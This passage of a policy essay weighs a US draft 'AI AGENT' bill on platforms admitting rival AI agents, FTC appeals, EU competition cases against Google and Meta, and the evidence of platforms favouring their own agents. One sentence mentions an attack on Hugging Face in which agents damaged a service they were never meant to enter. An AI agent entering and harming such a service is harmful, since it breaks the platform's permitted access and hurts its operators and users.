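Platforms need some power to refuse even registered agents, because a developer may pass the FTC's evaluation and later lose its customers' passwords to a thief. Under the draft, a platform would write its own privacy and security standards, consistent with industry practice and only as strict as reasonably necessary. It would file them with the FTC, which would publish them.

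A platform that has its own agent could use this power to protect users or to keep competitors out. A rule against agents storing Amazon passwords would protect customers, and any competent developer could comply. Requiring developers to have operated for five years and carry $100 million of insurance would also reduce some risks, but it would exclude nearly every startup. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rule was meant for security or as an excuse to exclude competitors, as with carriers' claims of reasonable network management, because the wording can be the same in both cases.

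Under the draft, a platform that refuses an agent on security grounds would have to explain the decision to the developer and send a report to the FTC. The report would become public once sensitive information was removed. The developer would have 14 days to fix the problem, and the platform could keep the agent out during that time. The draft puts the number 14 in square brackets, which usually means it was not settled. The developer could also appeal to the FTC.

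The appeal has two weaknesses. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a shopping agent that Amazon excludes in early November could miss the entire Christmas season even if it wins. And the FTC could restore access only if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or not supported by the information the platform submitted. A platform with a plausible explanation and a well-prepared file could therefore keep an agent out even if a milder measure would have worked.

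Pattison and colleagues' test would be harder to pass. If a platform could protect passwords by blocking an agent only at the sign-in page, a total ban would fail the test. The draft already requires the security standards to be reasonably necessary, so Congress could apply the same requirement to each refusal. It could also set a deadline for appeals, such as 30 days, and require the platform to show that its own agent meets the standards it applies to others.

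### WhatsApp and European competition law

Existing European competition law can sometimes require a company to admit rivals. It forbids a company to abuse a dominant position in a market. In February 2025 the EU's highest court applied this rule to Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make the system work with an Italian company's app for finding electric car chargers.

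The court set a far more demanding rule than *Trinko*, holding that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the rival could survive without access, provided the dominant company built the platform for others to use as well. The company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must make access possible within a reasonable time and may charge a fair price.

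WhatsApp is a similar case, because Meta had invited other businesses to use it. In October 2025, Meta announced terms against rival chatbots, but an airline could still use a chatbot to answer its customers because AI was not the airline's main product. The terms therefore restricted companies based on what they sold, regardless of how their chatbots behaved.

The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025, leaving out Italy, where the national authority already had a case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that the company had probably abused a dominant position, and said it intended to order temporary access for rivals. Such an order requires evidence of a likely infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission feared that users would settle on Meta AI before the full investigation finished. Meta replied that people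 could easily reach other chatbots through app stores, websites and their phones.

In March 2026, before the Commission had reached a final decision, Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months if they paid a fee on messages. A fee can exclude a competitor almost as well as a ban. If the fee were 5 cents per reply, a chatbot company would owe Meta about $30 a month for a customer who receives 20 replies a day, more than the $20 that many AI companies charge for a monthly subscription. If Meta charged its own assistant the same fee, it would be paying itself. A requirement to admit rivals therefore needs a rule about fees, such as the AI AGENT draft's requirement that they reflect costs and risks.

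The European approach can be quick, as Italy's order to suspend Meta's terms showed, and it doesn't require agents to register. But it depends on proving that a company is dominant, and each case concerns a particular company's conduct. It would do little to help a student whose agent fails the bot checks of a shop with a small share of the market.

### Has the evidence changed the case for waiting?

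Alan Chan, who knew of no evidence that providers were favouring their own or their partners' agents, recommended that governments monitor the problem before intervening. The speed at which the technology is changing is a good reason to wait. The AI AGENT draft gives the government's standards institute 180 days to identify suitable protocols or write its own, but Poppy, for example, went from its first draft to an incompatible version 1.0 in about five weeks. A law could make everyone build an interface that developers had stopped using. The bill's prerequisites, including protection for privacy and security, were not yet in place in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*.

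The attack on Hugging Face is another reason for caution because it shows how much damage agents can do to a service they were never supposed to enter, though it isn't evidence of favouritism. Davis Wright Tremaine asks to what extent compulsory access would give attackers more ways in. The bill's separate entrance might reduce that risk, but only if the law let platforms close it quickly.

Still, the evidence of favouritism is stronger now than when Chan wrote. Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp closely fits his concern. Amazon's block on outside agents may fit it too, though its security complaints make its motives harder to judge. Muse's agreements with Walmart and other shops are weaker evidence, because the shops haven't promised to exclude anyone else.

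There is much less evidence about the other layers. There is no public case of a compute host slowing down a competitor's agents or a protocol operator giving some agents' messages priority. Nor has anyone documented the secret exemptions from bot checks that Chan described. But few people have looked for these practices, and they would be hard to notice from outside, so testing by consumer protection agencies is still worthwhile.

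The evidence supports passing a narrow law now that requires a large platform with its own agent to admit competing agents that meet the same published conditions, and to explain any refusal. The case for making every large site build an interface for agents is weaker, especially for sites with no agent of their own to favour. A disclosure requirement could apply more widely, because compliance would cost little and wouldn't tie anyone to a protocol. Pattison and colleagues consider it the part of their proposal most likely to pass. The FTC may already be able to act against some companies that sell subscriptions while secretly blocking their customers' agents.
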